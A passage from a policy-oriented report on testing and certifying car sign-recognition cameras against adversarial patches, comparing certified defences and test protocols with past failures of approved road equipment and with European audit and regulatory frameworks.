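APGD, a widely used attack, scored 90.9 per cent on small images when the researchers ran it from one software library and 26 per cent from another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Some other attacks crashed under certain conditions. A network could therefore look robust because a laboratory had used a weaker implementation of the attack.

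AttackBench does not cover patches or printed signs, so its scores do not apply directly to cameras in cars. A standard for cameras would still have to specify more than the name of an attack. It could require the laboratory to test its attack software first on a reference network with known weaknesses, as a road-marking laboratory tests a new tyre on a control plate. The lowest curve includes only the 102 attacks, and a better attack would lower it further.

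### What certified patch defences prove

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical proof that covers every pattern a patch of a given size could contain, including patterns nobody has thought of.

One family of these defences uses masks, blank areas that hide part of the picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The defender arranges the masks so that, wherever a patch of the declared size sits, at least one mask covers it completely. The defender then covers the clean picture with every possible pair of masks. If the network gives the right answer every time, the picture is certified.

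If an attacker now adds a patch, one of the masks covers it completely, and the masked picture is the same as the clean picture under that mask. The network therefore gives the right answer whichever second mask the defence adds. With any other first mask, the network can't give the same wrong answer for every second mask, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right answer. The defence can recover the right answer without knowing where the patch is or what it looks like.

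The proof assumes that the attacker uses only one patch, that the patch fits inside a square of the declared size, and that every pixel outside it is unchanged. The network must also read the clean picture correctly.

A laboratory can certify pictures from a test collection that are known to be clean, but that information isn't available for a camera's pictures on the road. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier mask-based defences can never certify a picture in which a patch has changed the network's answer. The certificate requires the network to give the same answer for the unmasked picture and every masked version, but the answer changes when a mask hides the patch.

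The defence MRCert uses up to four masks at a time to determine whether a picture contains no effective patch, one or more than one, and then applies a different rule to each case. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, its "adversarial certified accuracy" is 35.1 per cent for patches 16 pixels wide, so the guarantee covers patched versions of about a third of the pictures. An earlier defence, PatchCURE, fails completely on this measure.

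The guarantee takes a lot of computing. To certify a clean picture in use, MRCert checks every combination of up to three masks. With 36 masks, for example, that would be 7,806 combinations per picture, and a car's camera takes many pictures a second.

The patches in these studies are also small. In an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a patch 16 pixels wide covers half a per cent of the area. *CertMask* (2025) reports ImageNet tests with patches of 1 to 3 per cent. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) includes tests on German traffic signs with patches of 2 per cent, using a method meant to detect a patch and give a warning. Larger patches are harder to certify against. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the certified accuracy of two earlier methods falls to zero for patches 96 pixels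 wide.

If a stop sign 76 centimetres across fills the picture, 2 per cent of the picture is a square with sides of about 11 centimetres, big enough to cover the two-inch strip of tape in McAfee's test. The ten-inch patch in REAP would cover about 11 per cent, and the 2018 stickers were larger in total and separate from one another. The proof does not cover projected light, which can change the whole sign. It also applies only to classifying a picture, not to the earlier step of finding the sign in the street.

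Within these limits, certification provides the upper limit on S_max that testing cannot:

S_max ≤ Σ w(θ) · max p(a, θ)

The right-hand side lets the attacker use a different patch for every view, so it can't be smaller than the success rate of any single patch. The maximum is zero in each certified view. If a defence certified 90 per cent of the views in which it reads the clean sign correctly, no patch of the declared size could succeed in more than 10 per cent of them. A laboratory could estimate the certified share from a random sample of views with ordinary statistics. At the 35.1 per cent that MRCert reaches on ImageNet, the limit would be too weak to be much use. Results for road signs could be better because there are far fewer categories to confuse.

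### An illustrative test of one claim

The following protocol is only an illustration, and no authority uses it. It tests one narrow claim about one model of car.

| Element | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Sign | Speed limit of 50 km/h |
| Patch | Stickers covering up to a tenth of the sign |
| Attacker's knowledge | Can buy the car and watch its display, but does not have the network's weights |
| Distance | From 60 metres away until the car passes the sign |
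| Speed | 30 to 70 km/h |
| Light | Dry daylight, 2,000 to 30,000 lux |
| Failure | The display shows a wrong limit, or none, as the car passes the sign |
| Pass criterion | Failure on less than 5 per cent of approaches, with 95 per cent confidence, for each patch tested |

A declared limit on the attacker's effort, such as an attack potential score, would complete the definition of the class.

In the laboratory stage, a team spends a fixed time, perhaps six weeks, looking for patches that work. It first tries its methods on the reference network. It then computes several thousand patches on substitute networks, shows them on a screen to the car's camera and software, and prints the best hundred. After measuring the prints from many positions, the team picks the three that cause the most errors, each from a different method to avoid near copies. It records the choice before the road stage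 begins. Some patches may have reached the top three by luck, but this does not bias the verdict, which depends only on new runs.

In the road stage, the car drives past each of the three patches 59 times, for a total of 177 runs. For each run, the team draws the speed, lane position and time of day at random from the declared ranges, and it spreads the runs over several days. The car passes if it fails none of these runs. The team also mixes in runs past a clean sign and past one with meaningless stickers. These extra runs do not affect whether the car passes, because any wrong display past a patch counts against it whatever the cause, but they help to explain a failure.

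The usual correction for testing several hypotheses is unnecessary here, because the car has to pass all three tests, so an extra test does not add another chance of a wrong certificate. A certificate is wrong only if at least one patch has a true success rate of 5 per cent or more. The car would have to pass that patch 59 times without a failure, which has a probability of at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. The other two patches can only make a pass less likely. If the car needed to pass only one of the three tests, three bad patches would give it three chances, and the risk would rise to about 14 per cent.

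This strictness works against the manufacturer. A car that each patch fools in 1 per cent of runs would pass all three tests only 17 per cent of the time. If each test had 181 runs and allowed up to four failures, the car would pass all three 89 per cent of the time. But the tests would then take 543 runs, or about 26 hours of driving at the pace of Wang and colleagues, instead of eight and a half.

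The laboratory must choose between these versions in advance. Suppose it planned 59 runs but extended the test to 93, with one failure allowed, whenever it saw one failure. A patch with a true success rate of 5 per cent would then pass 7.5 per cent of the time, although each version on its own keeps that risk below 5 per cent.

A pass would cover only the average result for three patches under the declared conditions. A fourth patch might work better than any of them, and one of the three might work reliably in some rare light within the declared range. The test leaves out night, rain, other types of sign, larger stickers, projected patterns, false signs at the roadside and any later version of the car's software.

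## How approved equipment has failed on the road

Approved equipment has been in use long enough to show how well passing a test predicts later performance. Some products failed in road conditions that the test had left out. Others failed because the manufacturer had tuned them to the test, or because the units in use no longer matched the approved sample. Fixing one of these causes may not fix the others.

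### Diesel cars that recognised the laboratory

Until 2017, a new type of diesel car in the European Union had to meet its limit for nitrogen oxides only in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers at 20 to 30 °C while a driver followed the New European Driving Cycle, a published pattern of speeds lasting just under 20 minutes. Between 2000 and 2014 the limit fell by 84 per cent, from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2014 that emissions on the road had fallen by only about 40 per cent. The 15 modern diesels it examined emitted about seven times the limit on average.

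The same group had paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so ordinary driving alone could not explain the excess. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, and fully switched on the emission controls only during it. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

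Some tuning to the test is harder to distinguish from an ordinary gap in the test. After the scandal, Volkswagen gave some cars an update that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The laboratory test was run at 20 to 30 °C, within that range, but much of a European winter is colder. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was also a defeat device, the legal term for a design that weakens emission controls in normal use. Volkswagen could justify it only under a narrow exception for protecting the engine from sudden damage.

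The EU added a road test for new types of car in September 2017. A tester fixes portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, split about equally by distance between town, country and motorway. The car passes if

E ≤ CF · L

where E is the measured emission per kilometre, L the laboratory limit and CF the conformity factor, an allowance for the road test.

| New types from | Conformity factor for NOx | Highest result allowed for a diesel car (mg/km) |
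|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The first factor gave manufacturers time to adapt, while the later ones allow only for the uncertainty of the instruments. A trip does not count if it falls outside set ranges of temperature and altitude, or if the driving is unusually aggressive. Normal conditions run from 0 to 30 °C and up to 700 metres above sea level. In an extended range, from −7 to 35 °C and up to 1,300 metres, the original rules divided the emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit.

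Manufacturers can no longer program a car to recognise the test from one sequence of speeds, although they still know the range of conditions it covers. Roadside measurements in European cities have since shown much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved with the road test than from earlier ones.

### A guardrail terminal that passed twice

The end of a steel guardrail can spear a car that hits it head-on. The Joint AASHTO-FHWA Task Force's *Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes* describes decades of attempts to prevent this. One terminal worked well for large cars in crash tests in the early 1970s, but in later tests it tended to spear small ones. More recent terminals have a steel head that a car pushes along the rail. The head bends or flattens the rail and forces it to one side, which absorbs the car's energy.

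These products do not go through type approval in the United States. Developers have them crash-tested, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tells the states by letter which ones have passed. Trinity Industries, which makes the most common of them, the ET-Plus, was sued after it narrowed a guide channel in the head from five inches to four. ABC15 reports that the suit alleged Trinity had changed the design without proper testing or approval, and that critics said the new heads jammed and speared cars. A jury found against Trinity in 2014, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 2017.

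The FHWA had meanwhile asked for new tests. According to FHWA's *Retesting of the ET-Plus*, an independent laboratory ran eight tests between December 2014 and January 2015, four at each of two rail heights. The terminals came from the stock of California's transport department, so that they would represent those on the road. An outside expert and engineers from at least eight states attended. The terminal met all the criteria. The U.S. Department of Transportation also reported that measurements of more than 1,000 installed units showed that the tested units were representative. It said the measurements did not support an allegation that Trinity had made a second version of the four-inch head.

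These checks worked well for investigating the suspicion that the product had changed since its test, but they could not show how it performed in crashes unlike the test. Those crashes turned out to be the main problem. The task force collected 1,231 crash cases and chose 161 for close review, most of them severe crashes involving the ET-Plus. It found weaknesses when a car hit the terminal sideways, with a front corner or with very high energy, and when crews had installed it badly or on uneven ground. Similar terminals from other makers had the same weaknesses. The task force advised against repeating the tests because the 1993 crash-test criteria covered none of these impacts.

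It is still hard to say whether the ET-Plus was more dangerous than its predecessor, the ET-2000. A University of Alabama at Birmingham study, which the task force summarises, compared severe crashes in Missouri with the number of terminals of each type on a sample of roads.

| Terminal | Number in the sample | Fatal or serious crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-2000 | 961 | 49 | 4 |
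| ET-Plus | 1,200 | 93 | 17 |

The ET-Plus had 1.52 times as many fatal or serious crashes per terminal as the comparison group, and 3.40 times as many fatal ones. Three independent reviewers questioned the method. Even if the method was sound, the ratio for fatal crashes depends on about four deaths in the comparison group, and its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 10. The study also could not separate the four-inch heads from the five-inch ones, so it provides little evidence about the disputed change. In Pennsylvania, 1.4 per cent of crashes into Trinity's terminals were fatal, the same share as for all terminals.

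The US Government Accountability Office found in its audit *Highway Safety* (2016) that few states had evaluated how roadside equipment performed in service, partly because they lacked inventories of what they had installed. It also found that six of the nine American crash-test laboratories evaluated products developed by employees of their own parent organisation, and that the Federal Highway Administration relied heavily on the laboratories to decide whether a product had passed.

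ENR, an engineering magazine, reported that the FHWA began to require that modified devices be crash-tested, even if the original had passed, and that financial conflicts of interest be disclosed. The FHWA also ran a pilot with four states and a turnpike authority, whose staff photographed and recorded terminals after head-on crashes (FHWA, 2021). The pilot showed that highway agencies could collect such data in their normal work, but it did not compare products. In April 2026, GAO still listed three of its recommendations as open, on laboratory independence, outside verification of results and research into in-service performance. The FHWA told GAO that it planned no further research into in-service performance.

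### A speed camera and a moving reflection

German speed cameras must pass a much more demanding test than the sign readers in European cars. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), the national measurement institute, explains its procedure in *Zur Nachprüfbarkeit eines geeichten Messwertes* (2019). The manufacturer must disclose every detail of the design. PTB looks for situations that might cause the algorithm trouble and builds tests around them. It also runs the camera beside reference equipment, in public traffic where possible, for many thousands of vehicle passes in different light and weather. The camera fails if it gives a single reading outside the error limits or assigns a single speed to the wrong vehicle. Other bodies then check each unit before use and recalibrate it every year.

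The Leivtec XV3 received its approval in July 2009. It measures speed by timing laser pulses that bounce off an approaching car. If the reflection shifts from one part of the car to another during the measurement, such as from the number plate to something behind the windscreen, the camera may treat the shift as movement of the car. In a simplified calculation, the relative error is

e = δ / d

where δ is the shift and d the distance the car travels during the measurement. A shift of half a metre over 12 metres gives an error of about 4 per cent. German rules allow 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h and 3 per cent above that.

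trans.info (2021) reports that in August 2020 two identical XV3 speed cameras gave clearly different speeds for the same vehicle. PTB's *Zwischenstand im Zusammenhang mit mutmaßlichen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2020) records what followed. PTB could not reproduce the errors at first, but later did so at its reference site. In December it approved amended instructions that ruled out the known cases of error. Three months later another group of outside experts produced errors while following the new instructions, and the manufacturer asked operators to stop official measurements.

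PTB's final account, *Abschlussstand im Zusammenhang mit unzulässigen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2021), states that the thousands of passes in the approval test produced no unacceptable errors. Even with specially prepared cars, some with reflectors inside the cabin, PTB needed well over a thousand passes to find a combination of car, camera position and speed that sometimes produced one. The largest error it measured at speeds up to 100 km/h was 5.29 km/h, in the driver's favour. The outside experts had also found errors against the driver. All the known errors occurred when the measuring distance was under 12.2 metres, which fits the formula, since a given shift causes a larger speed error over a short distance.

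PTB's figures are consistent with a sound test of ordinary traffic. If 5,000 random passes produce no error, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is 0.06 per cent. A camera at that limit would mismeasure 60 cars in every 100,000, and somebody who looks for the right reflections can find errors far more often than random traffic would. PTB also tests cameras against deliberate attacks, but it describes these as information security tests of hardware and software. A reflector in the cabin changes what the laser measures without altering either, much as a magnet causes false readings in a tachograph's motion sensor.

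The measured errors led courts to require checks even on readings far over the limit. German courts normally accept a speed reading without further proof if it comes from a "standardised measuring method", one that can be expected to give the same results under the same conditions. BayObLG's *Gegenwärtig nicht standardisierte Geschwindigkeitsmessungen bei Einsatz des Messgeräts ‚Leivtec XV3‘* (2021), a decision of Bavaria's highest regional court, withdrew that status from the XV3. The court set aside the conviction of a driver recorded at 39 km/h over the limit and told the lower court to have an expert examine the reading. The driver was very probably speeding, because 39 km/h is far more than any error PTB measured. Verkehrsrecht aktuell's *Messung mit Leivtec XV3 und toleranzwert beim Nachfahren* (2022) reports that most other higher regional courts also stopped treating the XV3's method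 as standardised, although Schleswig's did not.

The XV3 also had a small problem with conformity of production. PTB (2016) found that some cables supplied up to 2015 were a few centimetres longer than the three metres the approval allowed. This was a formal breach, separate from the later measuring errors, but inspectors who saw the cameras every year had not noticed it.

### Clothing that hides a pedestrian

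In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, Kidd and Spivey dressed an adult mannequin in four outfits and moved it across a dark road in front of three small SUVs (*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, 2025). Nobody intended the outfits to deceive the cars. The cars were 2023 models on sale in the United States, so no authority had type-approved them. The tests are still relevant because testing organisations around the world use standard mannequins to judge pedestrian braking, and the outfits departed only slightly from that standard.

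Each car approached at 40 km/h. The researchers set the street lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux and ran up to three trials in each condition, 167 in all. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the trials with dipped headlamps. A reduction of 100 per cent means the car stopped in time.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None without street lighting, some with it | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
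| Black with a reflective jacket | None | 53%, 58% and 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | None | None | 100% in all trials but one |
| White | None without street lighting, some with it | About 34%, whatever the lighting | 100% |

The strips are meant to help human drivers, who recognise a person more easily when they can see the joints moving. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the Honda and the Mazda may have detected separate bright pieces instead of a body. Testers also have to vary conditions in combination, because the reflective jacket improved the Mazda's braking on an unlit road but worsened it at 20 lux.

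With three cars and so few trials per condition, the results cannot show how common the weakness is. The researchers also did not test real safety clothing, which usually has its strips on fluorescent material. But AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the American Automobile Association found similar variation with the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

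Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly, and they recommend more varied clothing in tests. Such narrow design would be a mild form of tuning to the test. It requires no bad faith, because an engineer who has to make a car brake for one mannequin in one outfit will naturally spend most of the effort on that.

### Tests that did track safety

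The laboratory cycle that failed for diesels worked much better for petrol cars, whose NOx emissions on the road fell roughly in line with the limits. A petrol car's catalytic converter, once warm, cleans the exhaust well in most kinds of driving. Controlling NOx in a diesel uses fuel, adds expense or inconveniences the driver, so manufacturers had a reason to do it only during the test. The same test can therefore predict road emissions well for one technology and poorly for another.

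Crash ratings offer some of the best evidence that standard tests can predict safety on the road. Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall reported in 2010 that in Swedish crashes between two cars, those with five stars from Euro NCAP had a 68 per cent lower risk of fatal injury than those with two. Euro NCAP had based the stars on a handful of standard collisions. The uncertainty was wide, and a rating is not an approval.

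Tests of pedestrian braking also match crash records in showing that the systems work less well in the dark. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that they cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, but Kidd and Spivey note that this benefit disappears on unlit roads at night. In track tests, the systems brake later and more gently in the dark.

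The evidence for guardrails is weaker. Deaths in which hitting a guardrail did the most harm fell by 53 per cent in the United States between 1979 and 2013, from 548 to 258, while all road deaths fell by 36 per cent. Better guardrails probably helped, but safer cars and wider use of seat belts may have too. In Illinois, crashes into terminals that had passed crash tests scored 0.24 on an index of injury severity, compared with 0.81 for older designs. But the comparison covered only 48 crashes, and two serious injuries account for most of the difference. Crash records from Michigan for 2011 and 2012 show no significant difference in moderate or worse injuries between terminals that met the 1993 criteria and those that did not.

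### Which checks catch which failures

| Case | Conditions outside the test | Tuning to the test | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel cars | Cold weather, real traffic | Proven | Updates with a temperature window |
| ET-Plus | Side, corner and high-energy impacts | No evidence | Alleged, but retested units passed |
| Leivtec XV3 | Shifting reflections over a short distance | No evidence | Cables slightly too long |
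| Pedestrian braking | Reflective clothing, poor light | Possible, without intent | Not examined |

Unannounced or unpredictable tests work best against tuning to the test. The American road measurements exposed Volkswagen because its software could not detect that the cars were being tested. Such tests are less useful for finding failures in untested conditions, since a surprise test with the usual mannequin would still have missed the effect of the reflective strips.

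Independent samples guard against a product that has changed or that the manufacturer has specially prepared. In the ET-Plus case they made the retest credible, which mattered a good deal in a dispute about fraud. But the eight crash tests put representative terminals through the usual test conditions, so they could only confirm the original result.

Of these measures, only in-service checks can reveal conditions nobody thought to include in the approval test, but their value depends on what the equipment is compared with. The XV3's yearly calibration compared each unit with the requirements it had already passed, so it missed what the approval test had missed. The outside experts found the error by measuring the same car with a second instrument. Crash records can provide a similar check on guardrails, but only if they include which terminal the car hit, how, and at what speed. The FHWA's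 pilot made such records possible but has not yet produced an answer.

### If the patches were public

If a regulator published a catalogue of adversarial patches and required every sign-reading camera to withstand them, manufacturers would almost certainly tune their cameras to the test again. They would not need a defeat device, because they could train the cameras on the published patterns.

A laboratory could measure this much as the diesel road test does, by testing each camera on both the published patches and new ones, made by the same methods, that the manufacturer has not seen. If the published patches may succeed in at most 5 per cent of trials, a conformity factor of 1.5 would allow the new ones to succeed in 7.5 per cent. A camera fooled by the published patches in 1 per cent of trials and by the new ones in 30 per cent would be overfitted to the published patches. Telling 5 per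 cent from 7.5 per cent would take well over a thousand trials, which is practical with a camera on a bench but not with a car on a track.

Conditions outside the test would be a more serious problem than they were for guardrails or diesels, because attackers can read the test catalogue and choose conditions it leaves out. If it covers stickers in daylight, an attacker has good reason to try a projector at dusk. Random sampling within the published range works well against tuning to the test, but it doesn't protect against attacks outside that range. Regulators could keep some test conditions secret, but then manufacturers would find it harder to know what they had to achieve, and laboratories would find it harder to compare results.

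A public catalogue of patches would make it easier to check for changes after approval. Anyone with the car and a printer could repeat the tests after a software update, whereas checking a guardrail takes a crash-test site. A failure would show that the update had weakened the camera, but a camera that passed could still be vulnerable to new patches.

In-service checks would probably catch the fewest attacks. A damaged guardrail stays at the roadside until a crew repairs it, but a sticker on a sign may be gone within the hour, and nothing prompts a car that misread the sign to record an error. The monitoring duties for automated driving could improve the records. For ordinary cars, inspectors would need an equivalent of the second speed camera, such as an independent reading of the same sign, to compare with what the dashboard showed.

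## Audits and safety cases in place of fixed tests

A fixed test covers only the conditions its designers thought of, so some regulators also examine how a manufacturer looks for weaknesses in its own product. The most direct attempt to bring adversarial attacks into vehicle approval this way came from Germany, where in 2022 the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜViT worked out what an auditor should demand of a neural network in a car. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) explains that the work was needed because suitable standards, methods and requirements for the risks specific to AI were still missing.

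### Fifty requirements and a trial audit

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes 50 requirements that the partners drew up. These cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation over the system's whole life. The partners state how strongly they recommend each requirement at four risk levels, from ASIL A (the lowest) to ASIL D, so an auditor can pick the ones that suit the risk. The levels come from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety.

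For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies any numbers needed, describes the procedure, and gives a pass or fail verdict. To test this approach, the partners compared ten uses of AI in cars and chose sign recognition, which is cheap to build and simple to attack. They rated its safety importance as low because it only shows signs to the driver, but thought it might reach ASIL A if the car adjusted its own speed. They trained a standard network on 43 kinds of German sign and audited it against three of the 50 requirements.

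| Requirement | What the auditors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Set a limit of 90% accuracy and added simulated heavy rain to 2,580 pictures | 79%, fail |
| The same | Kept the limit and attacked the image files | 21%, fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Examined the documents, code and data | Pass |
| The network's decisions can be explained | Mapped which parts of the picture mattered most, for 60 pictures of each sign | Pass |

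The network passed the check on explanations even though it misread four out of five pictures under attack. The maps showed that it based its decisions on the centre of the picture, where the number or symbol is. The auditors wanted to see this, but it does not make the network hard to fool.

Sampling error did not cause the failures. With 2,580 pictures, the margin on the 79 per cent accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points either way. Whether the network passed depended much more on the limit chosen and on how heavy the simulated rain was. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose 90 per cent only as an example, and would leave the real figure to experts who know the application. The 79 per cent also does not measure the rain's effect alone, because the errors include pictures that the network would have misread in dry weather.

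The result under attack is harder to interpret because the auditors gave the attack's budget as 0.3 without saying how they measured it. They used PGD, which repeats the small step of the fast gradient sign method many times and keeps the total change within a budget. If each colour value could move by 0.3 of its full range, the changes would be easy to see. If 0.3 was the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), the average change would be well under one per cent of the range. A laboratory would need to know which measure the auditors used to repeat the audit.

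PGD alters image files. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks a larger threat and more important to test, but they did not test any. They named trials with real hardware and test facilities as a next step. They also trained the network themselves, without the usual variations in the training pictures, so its failure is not evidence about cars on sale.

BSI had tested sign classifiers before, with a stricter measure. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) counted a picture as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every variation the testers tried. The two networks classified 99.0 and 97.4 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly. Both performed well under noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness, but very badly with a single ordinary sticker when the testers varied its position, size and angle. When every pixel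 could change slightly, about half the pictures stayed robust on the less accurate network and virtually none on the more accurate one.

Combining conditions caused further errors. On one measure, 94.7 per cent of pictures withstood shifting and 93.0 per cent withstood rescaling, but only 85.5 per cent withstood both together. If the two kinds of failure had been independent, the figure would have been 88 per cent. An audit that checks each condition separately can therefore pass a network that fails when they are combined. Berghoff and colleagues called for concrete test criteria covering both random and deliberate disturbances, and wanted compliance to be compulsory.

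### What followed in Germany, France and the EU

The same three partners began a second project, AIMobilityAudit, to turn the requirements into concrete test criteria by September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. ADVISORI's *Digital attack surfaces in the car* credits it with a process for deriving and evaluating such criteria. The project's main result is probably BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), whose title closely matches that description and which was submitted to the UN's working party on automated vehicles in January 2025.

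Two manufacturers could follow the same process for deriving criteria and still arrive at different limits for the same sticker, each with a good justification. ADVISORI still sees significant gaps in requirements that an auditor could verify. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that BSI has since drafted an audit framework for AI systems of every kind, which it published in July 2026 and opened for comments until the end of August.

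France ran a larger project, PRISSMA, from April 2021 to April 2024. Its final report *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, deals with standards, evaluation protocols and coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible conditions is tested. Contributors include the national metrology laboratory LNE, the test-track operator Transpolis and STRMTG, a state body that oversees the safety of ski lifts and trams. This mix is unusual in the field, because most people who publish attacks have never had to make a measurement repeatable in another laboratory.

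*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), led by David Fernández Llorca of the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes a standard structure for auditing the security of a vehicle's AI against specific threats. Before the audit, an assessor estimates how likely each threat is, based on how concrete the research on it is. The four-level scale runs from theoretical work unconnected to any application to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. Sticker attacks would probably fall just short of the top level, because researchers have made them work on production cars but only in planned tests. The scale would keep auditors from spending all their time on attacks that exist only in theory, but it would also rank a new and dangerous attack low until somebody had used it.

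### Approving the management of cybersecurity

A compulsory audit of vehicle security already exists. UN Regulation No. 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) contains the text in force. The approval authority first assesses the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and treating risks during development, production and use. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer must also report the attacks it has observed to the authority at least once a year.

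The authority then approves each type of vehicle. The manufacturer submits a risk assessment, which must consider every threat listed in an annex and any other relevant risk. The authority or its technical service tests a vehicle to check that it has the documented protections. It tests only a sample of these protections and concentrates on risks rated high.

Regulation 155 sets no limits for particular attacks, so whether anyone tests an altered sign depends on the risk assessment. A manufacturer could argue that its assessment need not cover altered signs, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a stop sign touches no component of the car. Alagarswamy and colleagues also point out that the regulation does not consider AI.

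However, the annex lists the use of a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's readings, as lorry drivers did to trick their tachographs. Altering what a sensor measures can therefore count as a cyber threat even if the software stays intact. But the magnet has to be on the vehicle, and the annex's countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not address attacks that use a roadside sign.

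A manufacturer that includes altered objects has to rate the risk they pose. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) does this for a car that drives itself at least part of the time. It uses the method in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, which combines an attack's impact with its feasibility.

| Attack | Feasibility | Risk | Proposed treatment |
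|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted object placed in the scene | Medium: needs physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |
| Manipulated pictures slipped into the training data | High: easy | High | Monitoring of the data |

They also carried out the ISO 26262 safety analysis, which bases part of its rating on controllability, or whether the driver can prevent the harm. They gave crafted inputs the worst grade for controllability because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. The EU excuses speed assistance because a driver can see the real sign, but that reason does not apply to such a car.

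If a manufacturer adopted these ratings, altered objects would be among the first things for a technical service to test under Regulation 155. But the ratings are judgments, and another assessor could reach different ones. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars never worked, which is a reasonable argument for rating feasibility as low. BSI's figures also support a low rating. heise online's *BSI* (2025) describes the agency's review of 107 reports of weaknesses and incidents in the car sector from February 2024 to March 2025. Of the 59 reports that BSI classified, 46 came from research or security analysis, and criminals rarely exploited the weaknesses. BSI nevertheless names manipulated inputs to AI and sensors as a risk.

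### Adversarial examples in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no attack success rate above which a system fails. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so its drafters knew these were lacking.

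Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act places vehicles under type approval in a separate group. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rules under the vehicle laws. A carmaker will therefore have no duty to make its systems resist adversarial examples until the Commission writes one into a vehicle regulation, for instance by amending the speed assistance test. Taylor Wessing (2025) expects rules specific to the car industry to follow. The Commission has a good deal of freedom over what they contain, since it only has to take the Act's requirements into account.

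*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which comes from a project with the Swedish lorry maker Scania, matches each legal duty in the Act with engineering activities that can provide evidence for it. For robustness to attacks, one such activity is red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Scania's system monitors a vehicle's internal network for intruders, and the testers tried to deceive it with forged signals, including manipulations of the protocol that synchronises clocks. An auditor can use the matching to check that somebody attacked the system, but it does not specify how hard testers must try or how often their attacks may succeed.

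Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. Pavlitska and colleagues compared eight standards and reports, as well as the AI Act, and concluded that together they do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. ISO 26262 does not mention neural networks. ISO PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, has the most thorough guidance and recommends robustness tests, redundancy and more varied training data. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, mentions adversarial weaknesses and requires rigorous justification of any safety claim. None of them contains a pass criterion for an altered sign.

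The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards to support the AI Act, and the Commission cited this delay as a main reason for proposing to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. The amendment adopted in 2026 postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement has little direct effect on cars, but it reduces the pressure to agree on how to measure resistance to adversarial examples.

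### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars in two texts, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States.

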